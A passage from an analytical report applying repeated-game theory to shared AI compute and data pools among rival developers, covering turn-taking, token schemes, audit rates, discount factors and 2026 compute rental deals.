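More recent results are mostly consistent with this. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) reports scaling efficiency of 90 to 95 percent for well-tuned systems with a thousand GPUs or more, which is slightly less than proportional returns. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) covers several production clusters and reports that the network often dominated performance once a job used more than a few machines. The same model and software could scale very differently on different networks, so a single γ is unlikely to fit all clusters.

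The value of a share isn't always proportional to its throughput, though, because a large training run may need a minimum number of GPUs to hold the model or to finish in a useful time. According to *TRANSIT* (2026), distributed training jobs commonly request a fixed number of GPUs and can't start until they have them all. Half the pool is worth nothing to a developer whose job needs 60 percent of it, and two developers with such jobs would have to take turns.

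Frontier training can exceed the capacity of an entire public pool. The Council of the EU expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of the EU's AI Factories, which are public computing centres for AI, has. Developers also can't always build a large cluster by linking separate sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes how SpaceX struggled to connect its Memphis data centre to two other campuses more than ten miles away because of delays between the sites, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations.

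Taking turns can also make jobs finish earlier on average. Suppose two developers each have a job that would take the whole cluster one week. If they take turns, one job finishes after a week and the other after two. If they split the cluster at γ = 0.83, both finish after about 1.8 weeks. The average finish is earlier with turns for any γ above about 0.58, even though the split gives more total throughput (own calculations). Developers racing to release a model might care more about finishing dates than throughput. The theorem still wouldn't apply directly, because it assumes the same payoffs every turn, while the value of a turn here depends on how much of each job is left.

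Most research computing consists of smaller jobs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of that spending went to the runs that produced three companies' released models. It was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and more recently 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Three companies are a small sample, the estimates are rough, and some of the experiments are large. But a developer with two hundred small experiments to run would presumably start with the most promising ones, so the second half of a cluster would be worth less to it than the first.

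Exclusive turns would also leave many machines idle during this kind of work, while researchers fix bugs or decide what to try next. Idle capacity is already a problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52 percent in Microsoft's production clusters and attributes low utilisation in general to fixed allocations and cautious operating practices.

Simultaneous use can still do damage if the operator arranges it badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower because of network congestion. But it recommends giving each job a block of neighbouring machines, which takes far fewer machines than giving it the whole cluster.

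The interference assumption is thus plausible for a pool barely big enough for one large, synchronised training run, but implausible for one whose members mostly run experiments. Members who do both could take turns for the large runs and split the cluster the rest of the time, but the theorem wouldn't cover that mixture.

### The scheduler can enforce the turns

Even where taking turns is best, an operator doesn't need to deter intruders if it can lock them out. Clusters run scheduling software, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, that assigns jobs to machines. If it is developer A's turn, developer B's job waits in the queue.

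This is a serious objection to using the theorem for compute. With a working lock, the discount factor δ doesn't matter and there is no payoff floor. The operator could enforce the 8–2 split that was impossible with the noisy signal, even for developers who care nothing about next week. The theorem also assumes that every inactive player can gain by cheating, and the lock removes that opportunity. The objection doesn't apply to the packet server, because each user chooses its own sending rate.

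The objection seems right for machines in one data centre under one operator. In that case, monitoring matters only for what the scheduler doesn't control: whether developers exaggerate their needs, what they use the pool for, and what they do elsewhere.

The theorem's assumptions can fail when a rule bars certain purposes, such as training a model for cyberattacks. The scheduler controls the size and timing of a job, but a developer can describe the job falsely. For example, the permitted use might be worth 10 to the active developer, while the barred use is worth 12 but reduces the other developers' total payoff by 5. The barred use then lowers the overall total from 10 to 7. The theorem requires each developer's favourite outcome to be efficient, so it doesn't apply here (own calculation). The equilibrium described earlier could also reward cheating, because a bad signal benefits the active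 developer at the expense of the inactive ones, and here the active developer is the one who might be cheating.

A promise not to use outside compute comes closer to the model. Members of a pool might agree not to train elsewhere during another member's turn, perhaps to slow down a race between them. The inactive developer could then gain by secretly breaking the promise, and no scheduler can stop it. Suppose B is active and expects a payoff of 10, and A can gain 1 by secretly renting machines elsewhere. If the extra competition lowers B's payoff by 3, the total drops to 8, and the theorem could apply. If it lowers B's payoff by only 0.5, the total rises to 10.5, and the promise itself is wasteful (own calculations). Anyone who wants to use the theorem to enforce such a promise would first have to show that outside training harms the other members more than it benefits the developer doing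 it.

### Asking for more than you need

False claims of need are a different problem, because only the developer knows how much it values a turn. Economists have studied how to allocate a resource repeatedly in this situation when nobody can charge for it.

Suppose two developers share a cluster, and each has either an urgent job worth 10 or a routine job worth 4 every week, with equal probability. If the operator could tell urgent jobs from routine ones, the cluster would produce 8.5 a week on average. If the operator just asks, both developers will always answer "urgent", and the average will be 7, the same as under a fixed rota (own calculations).

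Each developer could be given 50 tokens for the next 100 weeks, with every urgent claim using one. If the other developer claims honestly, using a token raises the chance of getting the cluster from 25 to 75 percent. That increase is worth 5 to a developer with an urgent job but only 2 to one with a routine job, so developers do better by saving tokens for urgent weeks. The average is again close to 8.5 (own calculations), and nobody has to check whether any job was really urgent.

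*Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) models users who contribute machines to a common pool. Each user gets high value from each machine up to their current demand, and low value from any machine beyond that. Fixed shares give users no reason to lie about their demand, but they waste capacity when demand varies.

A popular alternative is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as demand allows. If the rule considers past allocations, users can gain by hiding their demand. In one example, three users share three units of a resource for three rounds, and one of them wants everything every round. That user increases its total from 3.375 units to 3.75 by asking for nothing in the first round. If the rule ignores past allocations, users may ask for machines they hardly need, provided spare machines have some value to them.

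Freeman and colleagues prove that when spare machines have some value, no rule can both make honesty optimal and always give machines to the users who value them most. Their token scheme, flexible lending, accepts some inefficiency but makes honesty optimal and guarantees every user at least half of what a fixed share would bring. In simulations, users got at least 98 percent of their fixed-share value, and 15 times that value on average. The average is presumably so high because users' demand comes in bursts. Rival developers who all want the whole pool all the time would have much less to lend one another.

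In *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, Blanchard and Jaillet study how much is lost by doing without money when a planner gives a single resource to one of several agents each round. The planner rewards and penalises agents by promising them more or less in future, much as the targets work in the algorithm of van der Schaar and colleagues. As agents become more patient, the loss shrinks at least as fast as √(1 − δ). When the agents' valuations vary smoothly, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore cut the loss roughly threefold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one (own calculation).

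The loss is smallest when agents often value the resource equally, because the planner can then shift a turn from one to another without reducing the total value. In the simple two-developer cluster, a turn is always worth 10 to whoever has it, so shifting turns never reduces the total, which helps explain how exact efficiency is possible there.

Tokens can replace monitoring when developers can hide only their needs. Tokens don't prevent barred uses or secret training elsewhere. They also work badly for a developer whose needs are urgent nearly every week, because it will run out of tokens about halfway through. Somebody still has to make sure that no developer joins under two names to collect two sets of tokens.

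### Data that everyone can use at once

When one developer copies a dataset, the others still have it. If contributing is worthwhile, the best outcome is usually for everyone to contribute and use the result.

Suppose two developers can each share a dataset every turn. Sharing lowers the contributor's payoff by 2, through preparation and lost advantage, and raises the other developer's payoff by 4.

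| | B shares | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

The developers face a textbook prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by withholding while the other shares, but the total value is then 2, compared with 4 when both share. This violates the interference assumption, and taking turns would waste half of the value (own calculations).

With only "good" and "bad" signals, the developers are back in the partnership of Radner and colleagues, where a failure didn't reveal who had slacked. Suppose a bad signal follows with probability f = 0.1 when both share and d = 0.5 when one withholds, and that both stop sharing for a while after some bad signals. To deter withholding, the punishment must cost each developer at least gain / (d − f), and honest developers suffer it with probability f. Each therefore loses

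f × gain / (d − f)

per turn on average, or 0.1 × 2/0.4 = 0.5. They get 1.5 each instead of 2, and more patience doesn't help once δ is high enough for the threat to work, at about 0.77 (own calculations). Better detection does help: with d = 0.9 the loss would be 0.25.

If reports indicate which developer fell short, that developer can be punished without the other suffering too. Under the 1994 folk theorem, sufficiently patient developers could then get close to 2 each. They still couldn't get exactly 2 each if every signal can occur by mistake, because both would have to keep sharing after every signal, so neither could be punished for falling short.

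### Finding out who fell short

Competitors may go beyond withholding data and share false data to hurt a rival. Suppose ten developers each measure the same quantity 1,000 times and pool the results to estimate its average. One of them adds 0.1 standard deviations to all of its measurements before sharing them. Only that developer can subtract the shift from its copy of the data. The shift moves the others' pooled average by 0.01 standard deviations, which is equal to its standard error (own calculation).

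Nobody could detect this from the pooled average alone, but whoever runs the pool can compare each contribution with the other nine. The dishonest developer's average will typically differ from the rest by three times the expected error. A test that flags any gap of more than twice the expected error would catch the dishonest developer about 84 percent of the time and wrongly flag an honest one about 5 percent of the time (own calculations). The announcement could then name the flagged developer.

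This test works only if honest developers' data would look alike. If one developer's data come mostly from hospital patients and another's mostly from students, an honest difference could look like fraud. The test also misses a developer that contributes only 500 of its 1,000 genuine measurements. Withholding the rest would increase its rivals' error by less than 3 percent (own calculation), so they probably wouldn't notice it in their results either. To catch it, the designer would need to know how much data each developer holds.

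Federated learning lets participants pool their data without moving it. Each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them and sends back an improved model. This goes on for many rounds, so it is a repeated game. A participant can be tempted to skip the training and still take the improved model.

Suppose there are ten participants, and each round of honest training lowers the participant's own payoff by 1 and raises everyone's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. Each participant gets 2 per round if all ten train, but one that free-rides while the other nine train gets 2.7. If everybody could see who had trained, the threat that the others would stop training for good would keep participants honest at any discount factor δ above about 0.26.

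Sharing efficiently is much harder if participants see only whether the joint model improved as much as expected, because one free rider in ten barely affects that. Suppose one free rider raises the probability of a bad signal from 10 to 15 percent. With collective punishment, the formula from the data-sharing example gives a loss of 1.4 per participant, leaving 0.6 of the original 2 even if participants are very patient (own calculations). Adding participants tends to make this worse, because each one then affects the signal less.

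The coordinator could instead test how much each participant's changes improve the model. However, those changes can reveal something about the underlying data. To protect privacy, some systems encrypt the changes so that the coordinator sees only their sum, which means it can't tell who did the work.

### When access uses data up

Some data does get used up, which makes it more like compute. For example, differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to every answer the data's owner gives. A number called ε measures how much each answer could reveal about any one person. These amounts add up, so an owner can set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, which developers can exhaust.

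For an average of values between 0 and 1 over N records, a standard form of noise has a standard deviation of √2/(Nε), so halving ε quadruples the variance of the noise. If developers value precision (one divided by the variance), half the budget is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so γ = 2 and exclusive use would be best. But returns stop increasing as the budget grows, because precision also depends on ordinary sampling error. For an evenly divided yes-or-no question and 10,000 records, the noise and the sampling error are equal at an ε of about 0.03 (own calculations), and well above that a larger budget adds little precision.

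A small privacy budget can therefore satisfy the interference assumption, but only if developers want different answers. If they want the same answer, the owner can answer the question once and share the result. The theorem also requires the pool to be equally useful next turn, but a spent privacy budget is gone unless new records arrive. As with compute, software can enforce the limit, here by refusing further questions once the budget is spent.

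Developers keep some questions out of training so that they can measure how good a model is. These held-out test sets also become less reliable with use, because the more scores a developer sees, the more luck can raise the best one. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a developer submits 100 versions of a model that would each get half of them right on average. If their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 54 percent, purely by luck (own calculation).

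But exclusive use would be pointless here, since a common test is mainly for comparing developers. A quota of submissions for each developer makes more sense than a rota. Monitoring would still help, because a developer could evade the quota with extra accounts or train on leaked questions. The test's owner could look for training on leaked questions by comparing each developer's scores on old and new questions, which again gives a signal about a particular developer.

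### Who shares what in 2026

Existing arrangements rely on prices and applications. SpaceX, for example, rents compute to rival AI developers. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that the deal has since expanded to hardware at Colossus 2. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

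Google also rents from SpaceX and will pay $920 million a month (Moon, 2026, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*). The deal covers about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029 (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity*). By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

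SpaceX allocates the capacity by contract. Anthropic has exclusive use of Colossus 1, which fits the theorem's recommendation for a machine that loses value when split, but it pays for this instead of waiting its turn. When developers can pay, prices also discourage them from exaggerating their needs. The reported terms cover price, capacity and notice, and give no sign that SpaceX audits what its customers run.

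Public pools don't charge, so they need another way to decide who gets what, and the EU's AI Factories use applications. EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offers free access and reviews each application against the conditions of the call. Its 2025 access rules reserve up to 30 percent of its share of computing time for industrial innovation, with free access for small AI companies. Slides from an event at VSC, Austria's scientific computing cluster, put the boundary between the fast track and the large-scale track at 50,000 GPU hours. That is enough to run 100 GPUs for about three weeks (own calculation), so many users can have allocations at the same time.

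Users of the AI Factories generally have to submit a report when they finish. The report is a weak signal about barred uses, because a user who broke the rules would be reporting on themselves. A scheduler can record machine hours independently, but those records wouldn't show whether the user spent the hours on the stated purpose.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computing, data and models. It started as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, and GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead an operations centre, with $35 million over five years from the National Science Foundation. Researchers apply for allocations,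 which can be small. For example, UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* describes startup projects for testing code and preparing a full proposal.

The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, run a common portal and support users. Bruch's list of its duties doesn't include checking what users run. The centre will also connect researchers to scientific data from a National Science Foundation programme. This arrangement is more like a library than a data pool among competitors, because it mainly gives researchers access to existing data and doesn't have to get rival developers to contribute their own data honestly.

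## How impatient can the developers be?

Two developers can be very impatient and still share a cluster efficiently, but the patience required rises quickly as others join. For n equal developers to split the full value equally, δ must be at least (n − 1)/n, however good the monitoring is. The minimum is 0.5 for two developers, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten (own calculation). Because δ applies per turn, a designer can partly make up for impatience by shortening the turns. But shorter turns waste more time on handovers and provide less evidence of cheating.

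### Why each extra developer makes it harder

The bound follows from the threshold formula, δ ≥ 1/(1 + S/T). S is the share of the pool's value that remains after everyone has received the payoff floor, so it can't exceed 1. T is the excess demand, which is at least n − 1 because giving all n developers exclusive use at once would take n times what is available. The threshold is therefore at least 1/(1 + 1/(n − 1)), which equals (n − 1)/n.

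The same number can be derived without the theorem. Suppose ten developers should each average 1 from a cluster that produces 10 a turn. Whoever goes first gets 10 immediately, which adds 10 × (1 − δ) to its long-run average. If δ is below 0.9, the first developer has already received more than its share, and later turns can't reduce that amount. The other nine must get their shares from later turns, so δ, the total weight on those turns, must be at least 0.9.

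Developers could still take turns below the bound, but those with late turns would do badly. In a strict rota of ten developers at δ = 0.8, the first averages 2.24 and the last 0.30 (own calculation). Drawing lots for places would make the rota fairer before the draw, but the developer who drew last place would be no more willing to wait.

Getting close to the bound requires floors close to zero. For that, monitoring must be accurate and an intruder must gain very little compared with the value of exclusive use. In the cluster from the earlier examples, an intruder gains 1 and exclusive use is worth 10. The table shows the lowest workable δ as more developers join that cluster (own calculations). The noisy signal is bad 10 percent of the time after correct use and 50 percent of the time after cheating.

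| Developers | Bound, (n − 1)/n | Near-perfect signal | Noisy signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | none | none |

"None" means the floors would use up the cluster's whole value, so the theorem's conditions fail at every δ. With the noisy signal, this happens once there are five developers. There might still be efficient equilibria that the theorem doesn't cover.

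The packet server is a less stylised case. Van der Schaar and colleagues simulated it with three users, for whom the bound is 0.67. In the 2015 version, the lowest workable δ ranges from about 0.66 to 0.80, depending on how much delay counts as a bad signal and how users weigh packet rate against delay.

### From discount factors to days

A developer's δ depends on how long a turn lasts. If it discounts continuously at a rate r per year and turns last τ years, then δ = e^(−rτ). At a rate of 100 percent a year, a payoff a year away is worth about 37 percent as much as the same payoff today. At that rate, δ is at least 0.9 if turns last no more than about 38 days, and at least 0.8 if they last no more than about 81 days (own calculations). At 10 percent a year, a more usual rate for a company's investments, turns could last over a year even at δ = 0.9.

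These two values of δ are the bounds for ten and five developers, and in both cases a full round of turns takes roughly 13 months. In general, every developer must get a turn within a little more than 1/r years, so adding developers mostly makes each turn shorter.

The chance that the arrangement ends adds to the discount rate. If the pool has a 50 percent chance of closing in any given year, the discount rate rises by about 69 percentage points, to 169 percent, and the longest turns shrink from 38 and 81 days to 23 and 48 (own calculation). If a turn on the cluster loses value every month because the chips age or rivals catch up, the rate of decline also adds to the discount rate, provided the gain from cheating falls equally fast.

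For developers in a race, it may be easier to ask what length of delay would halve the value of a turn. The table converts that delay into the longest workable turn, using the thresholds for the noisy signal (own calculations).

| A turn loses half its value in | 2 developers | 3 developers | 4 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 222 days | 74 days | 16 days |
| 6 months | 111 days | 37 days | 8 days |
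| 3 months | 55 days | 19 days | 4 days |

So two developers could take turns of nearly two months even in a very fast race, but four would have to swap every few days, which is hardly practical for large training runs.

The compute rentals agreed in 2026 give only a rough indication of which row fits AI developers. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google run until mid-2029, so both customers apparently expect today's chips to remain useful for almost three years. But this is little evidence of how much a lead over rivals is worth after six months. Either side can also leave the Anthropic deal on 90 days' notice. In a pool with the same notice period and 38-day turns, members could count on only two more complete turns at any time (own calculation).

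Developers may also disagree about how long the race will last. Suppose one expects it to end in about two years and another in about ten, and each thinks the chance of it ending is constant over time. If both otherwise discount at 100 percent a year, their total rates are 150 and 110 percent. At δ = 0.8, the longest turn is 54 days for the first developer and 74 for the second (own calculations). The first developer's longest turn is only about a quarter shorter because ordinary impatience is already so high. The disagreement would matter much more if one of them expected the race to end in six months, since its longest turn would then be 27 days.

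Uncertainty about δ is itself a problem. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) notes that players are often unsure how long their interaction will last, and studies equilibria that are robust to the exact discount rate. The algorithm of van der Schaar and colleagues isn't robust in this way. It only just deters cheating, so an inactive developer less patient than assumed would probably cheat.

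### When the end is in sight

An uncertain end lowers δ, but a known last turn is much worse. Suppose two developers agree to share the cluster for exactly 52 weeks. In week 52 the inactive developer has no future turns to lose, so it uses the cluster too. Both developers know this in advance, so nothing they do in week 51 can affect week 52. The inactive developer therefore has nothing to lose in week 51 either, and the same reasoning applies back to week 1.

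In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) state the general result that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects every time if the game is repeated any finite number of times. They also explore an exception, in which defection gradually becomes less attractive as players cooperate. If intruding no longer benefited a developer by week 52, perhaps because the developers had come to rely on each other's work, the threat of ending cooperation could again deter cheating in the early weeks.

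Now suppose the pool instead has a 1 in 52 chance of closing after each week. It still lasts 52 weeks on average, but developers always have future benefits to lose, and δ is about 0.98 for developers who are otherwise patient (own calculation).

Cooperation can fail even when nobody knows the exact end date. If everyone knows that after some point the chance of closure will always be too high for any cooperation, the turn before that point is effectively the last. A notice period creates a similar problem if one member's departure closes the pool. Once a member gives notice, everyone knows the last turn, so cooperation effectively ends that day. A rolling agreement with no fixed end would therefore be safer for a shared AI pool than a three-year contract.

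### Why not just shorten the turns?

If developers are too impatient for monthly turns, weekly turns would raise their δ. One drawback is the time lost to more frequent handovers, when one developer saves its work and another loads its own. A handover that takes a day wastes less than 3 percent of a 37-day turn, but a quarter of a four-day turn. The theorem leaves out this loss because it assumes the value of a turn doesn't depend on who had the previous one.

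The other drawback is that short turns leave less evidence. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players can't change their actions, and a shorter delay before players receive the accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but when the interest rate is low, shortening the period or the delay always makes less cooperation possible.

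The two-developer cluster has a similar trade-off. Suppose the evidence is unexplained slowdowns, which occur at random but more often when there is an intruder. The signal is bad if at least one slowdown occurs during the turn. The table uses slowdown rates that give a bad signal over a 30-day turn with the usual probabilities of 10 percent without an intruder and 50 percent with one (own calculations).

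| Length of turn | Bad signal after correct use | Bad signal after cheating | Lowest workable δ | Highest workable discount rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 days | 19% | 75% | 0.60 | 310% |
| 30 days | 10% | 50% | 0.66 | 510% |
| 20 days | 7% | 37% | 0.73 | 570% |
| 15 days | 5% | 29% | 0.83 | 460% |
| 7.5 days | 3% | 16% | none | none |

Cutting the turns from 60 days to 20 lets the developers be almost twice as impatient. If the turns are shortened further, the loss of evidence outweighs the gain in δ. With turns shorter than about 11 days, efficient sharing is impossible no matter how patient the developers are. In a 7.5-day turn, for example, cheating raises the probability of a bad signal by only 13 percentage points, so each developer's floor is 7.3 out of 10.

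The best turn length depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, so better monitoring would allow shorter turns. The designer could also keep turns short and announce one signal for several turns at once. The results of Pearce and colleagues suggest that delaying signals this way can help patient players, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes one signal per turn.

### How much patience does any cooperation need?

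The thresholds above are for sharing with no loss at all. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, instead derived a limit that applies to every equilibrium, efficient or not. For any player and any way of deviating,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

Each quantity is an average over the whole game, with earlier turns weighted more heavily. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies across turns. It matters because rewards and punishments work by giving a player more good turns or more bad ones, which is impossible if every turn has the same payoff.

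Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probability under compliance and under the deviation, square it, and divide by the probability under compliance. Then add up the results. If a good signal has probability 0.9 under compliance and 0.5 under cheating, detectability is

0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 = 1.78

(own calculation). Most of the detectability comes from the bad signal, which is rare unless somebody cheats. If the probability of a bad signal rose from 0.3 to 0.7 instead, the difference would still be 0.4, but detectability would be only 0.76.

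The proof starts from the fact that a player's future payoffs must depend on the signals, or the player would cheat. The noisier the signals, the more the future payoffs have to vary. This variation builds up from turn to turn, but the total is limited by how much the payoffs from individual turns vary.

Earlier bounds came from analyzing each history separately and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), because making one turn's signal especially important limits how much other turns' signals can matter. The bound holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator sees them all and privately tells each player what to do. A designer therefore can't avoid it by changing how signals are announced.

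In the two-developer cluster, the bound is very weak, requiring a δ of only about 0.01, compared with 0.66 for exact efficiency (own calculations). With an equal split, each developer is inactive half the time, so always intruding gains 0.5 per turn on average and has a detectability of 0.89. Payoffs alternate between 10 and 0, which gives a variance of 25. The bound is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that any cooperation is possible.

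Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on average payoffs is more informative when monitoring is poor and payoffs vary less. They apply it to a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the earlier data pool, where each developer gets 2 if both share their data and 0 if neither does. Each developer has its own public signal. If the signals are right 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.8, the developers can average at most 1.40 each. With signals that are right 90 percent of the time, the limit rises to 1.99 (own calculations from their formula).

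Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public monitoring with a separate signal about each player. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ and no signal is too rare, the players can achieve nearly every payoff that improves on one-off play. In a version of their example with very short turns, getting within 10 percent of the efficient payoff requires detectability of at least 2(1 − δ), but the proof guarantees this only at about 340(1 − δ) (own calculations from their formulas), so a designer would learn little from the result about how precise an audit should be.

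In that version, halving an already short turn roughly halves both detectability and 1 − δ. Their ratio stays about the same, so shortening turns further does not relax the bound.

### Pools with many members

In a large pool, one developer's cheating may barely affect a signal about the whole group. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies this problem when chance affects each player's result independently. It measures information by channel capacity, C, the most that a signal can reduce uncertainty about the players' results. An announcement that can only be "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit, however many developers it covers.

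With N players, what matters is the ratio

(1 − δ) × N/C

If the ratio of discounting (1 − δ) to information per member is large, cooperation is impossible, and players do little more than pursue their immediate interests. Less patient developers therefore need more information per member. If a pool grows from 5 members to 50, keeping the ratio constant takes ten times as much information per turn, or a 1 − δ only a tenth as large (own calculation). Making turns a tenth as long would lower 1 − δ enough, but the ratio would stay constant only if each turn still produced as much information as before.

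This result depends on independent noise. If the signal showed for certain whether anyone had cheated, one bit could be enough for a group of any size. With noise, some members of a large group will probably have bad results even if no one cheats, so a single cheater rarely changes the announcement.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that random audits use information almost as well as possible. In their audits, each member's result becomes public with probability C/N, independently of the others. Cooperation is then possible if (1 − δ) × N × log N/C is small enough. This condition is a factor of log N away from the limit.

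Collective punishment requires far more patience. If everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to be exponentially large in the number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and punishes individual offenders, for example by searching their sugar shacks and impounding their syrup.

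The rota falls somewhere in between, because the active developer gains what the inactive ones lose. The results for large groups describe how requirements grow with membership, but they don't give a minimum δ for a pool of four or five. The theorem's thresholds are a better guide for pools that small, and with the noisy signal they rule out a fifth member.

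## How precise should audits and reports be?

Audits have to be precise enough to pass a threshold, but more precision beyond it doesn't increase what the pool produces. The way the designer reports audits can matter more than how many it does. In the two-developer cluster, developers with a δ of 0.7 can share without loss if the designer audits about 41 percent of turns and announces only the failures. If the designer also announces which turns it audited, about 7 percent is enough (own calculations).

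### How many turns to audit

As before, exclusive use is worth 10 and joint use gives each developer 1, so an intruder gains 1. The designer now audits a random share s of turns. An audit flags cheating 90 percent of the time and honest use 5 percent of the time. These rates are illustrative, since real ones depend on who audits and what they can see. After each turn the designer announces either "failed audit" or "no failed audit", so the developers can't tell a passed audit from no audit.

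A failed audit is the bad signal. Its probability is 0.05s after honest use and 0.9s after cheating, so the temptation-to-detection ratio α is 1/(0.85s), and each developer's payoff floor is

μ = (1 − 0.05s) / (0.85s)

The table puts this into the threshold formula (own calculations).

| Share of turns audited | Payoff floor | Most unequal division | Lowest workable δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.12 | 8.88 to 1.12 | 0.57 |
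| 50% | 2.29 | 7.71 to 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 41% | 2.83 | 7.17 to 2.83 | 0.70 |
| 31% | 3.74 | 6.26 to 3.74 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 4.65 | 5.35 to 4.65 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 5.82 | none | none |

Auditing every other turn instead of every turn raises the required δ only from 0.57 to 0.65. Auditing a quarter of turns raises it to 0.93. If audits cover less than about 23 percent of turns, the two floors add up to more than 10, and no amount of patience is enough.

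The audits have to be unpredictable. If the inactive developer knew that nobody would check this week, it would use the cluster, whatever the average audit rate was.

A designer could also do fewer audits but make each one more accurate. At δ = 0.7, an audit that catches 90 percent of cheating has to cover 41 percent of turns, while one that catches only 70 percent has to cover 53 percent. An audit that catches 90 percent but wrongly flags a quarter of honest turns has to cover 50 percent (own calculations). The required coverage depends mainly on the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. False alarms do little damage here because the rota's punishments waste no turns, though developers might still object to an auditor who wrongly flagged a quarter of their honest turns.

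### What an audit is worth

The theorems leave out the cost of monitoring, but this example can include it. If each audit costs 1, a tenth of the value of a turn, then at δ = 0.7 auditing 41 percent of turns leaves 9.59 per turn after costs, and auditing every turn leaves 9. With too few audits to sustain the rota, the developers could fall back on joint use and a total of 2. A designer who cares about the net total should therefore audit 41 percent of turns.

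Unless audits are very expensive, their price doesn't change this answer. If the only alternative is joint use, the best choice is still 41 percent whether an audit costs 0.5 or 5. Auditing stops being worthwhile at nearly 20 per audit, twice the value of the turn (own calculations).

Auditing more than 41 percent of turns allows a wider choice of divisions. Developers might want an 8–2 split, for example, because one of them paid for most of the hardware. That split requires a floor of at most 2, which means auditing about 57 percent of turns (own calculation). The cluster still produces 10 per turn, so the extra audits make sense only if someone wants the uneven split enough to pay for them.

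A better reason to exceed the threshold is that the designer doesn't know δ exactly. Suppose it is either 0.6, which requires auditing 70 percent of turns, or 0.8, which requires 31 percent. At a price of 1 per audit, the higher rate costs an extra 0.39 per turn, while a collapse into joint use would cost 8. The higher rate is therefore better if the chance that δ is 0.6 exceeds about 5 percent (own calculation).

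The developers may also do better by giving up exact efficiency. They could agree to alternate strictly until the first failed audit, then both use the cluster every turn. At δ = 0.7, this deters cheating with audits on about 10 percent of turns. Honest developers would eventually fail an audit by mistake, after about 190 turns on average, but at that δ they care little about anything so far away. Their discounted total is 9.91. Accepting this small loss is better than auditing 41 percent of turns if an audit costs more than about 0.3 (own calculations).

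False alarms matter much more in this arrangement because its punishments destroy value. If audits wrongly flagged a quarter of honest turns, the discounted loss would rise from about 0.1 per turn to 0.6 (own calculation).

### Announcing which turns were audited

So far, the developers couldn't tell a passed audit from no audit. Suppose the designer now announces "not audited", "passed" or "failed" after each turn. It does no extra checking, and the developers still don't know in advance which turns it will audit.

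When audits are rarer, a developer must gain more by passing one instead of failing it. If the designer announces only failures, the developer collects the reward for good behaviour after every turn without a failure, including turns that nobody checked. Auditing less often then makes the reward larger without making it much rarer, so the floor rises. With three announcements, the developer can get the reward only after a passed audit, so the reward becomes rarer as fast as it grows, and the floor stays at 1.12 however few turns the designer audits (own calculation).

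The table shows what happens at δ = 0.7 to an inactive developer with a target, or promised average payoff, of 5 (own calculations).

| Next target after | Only failures announced, 41% audited | Audits and results announced, 10% audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | 7.17 | 7.14 |
| Passed audit | 7.17 | 7.40 |
| Failed audit | 5.93 | 2.35 |

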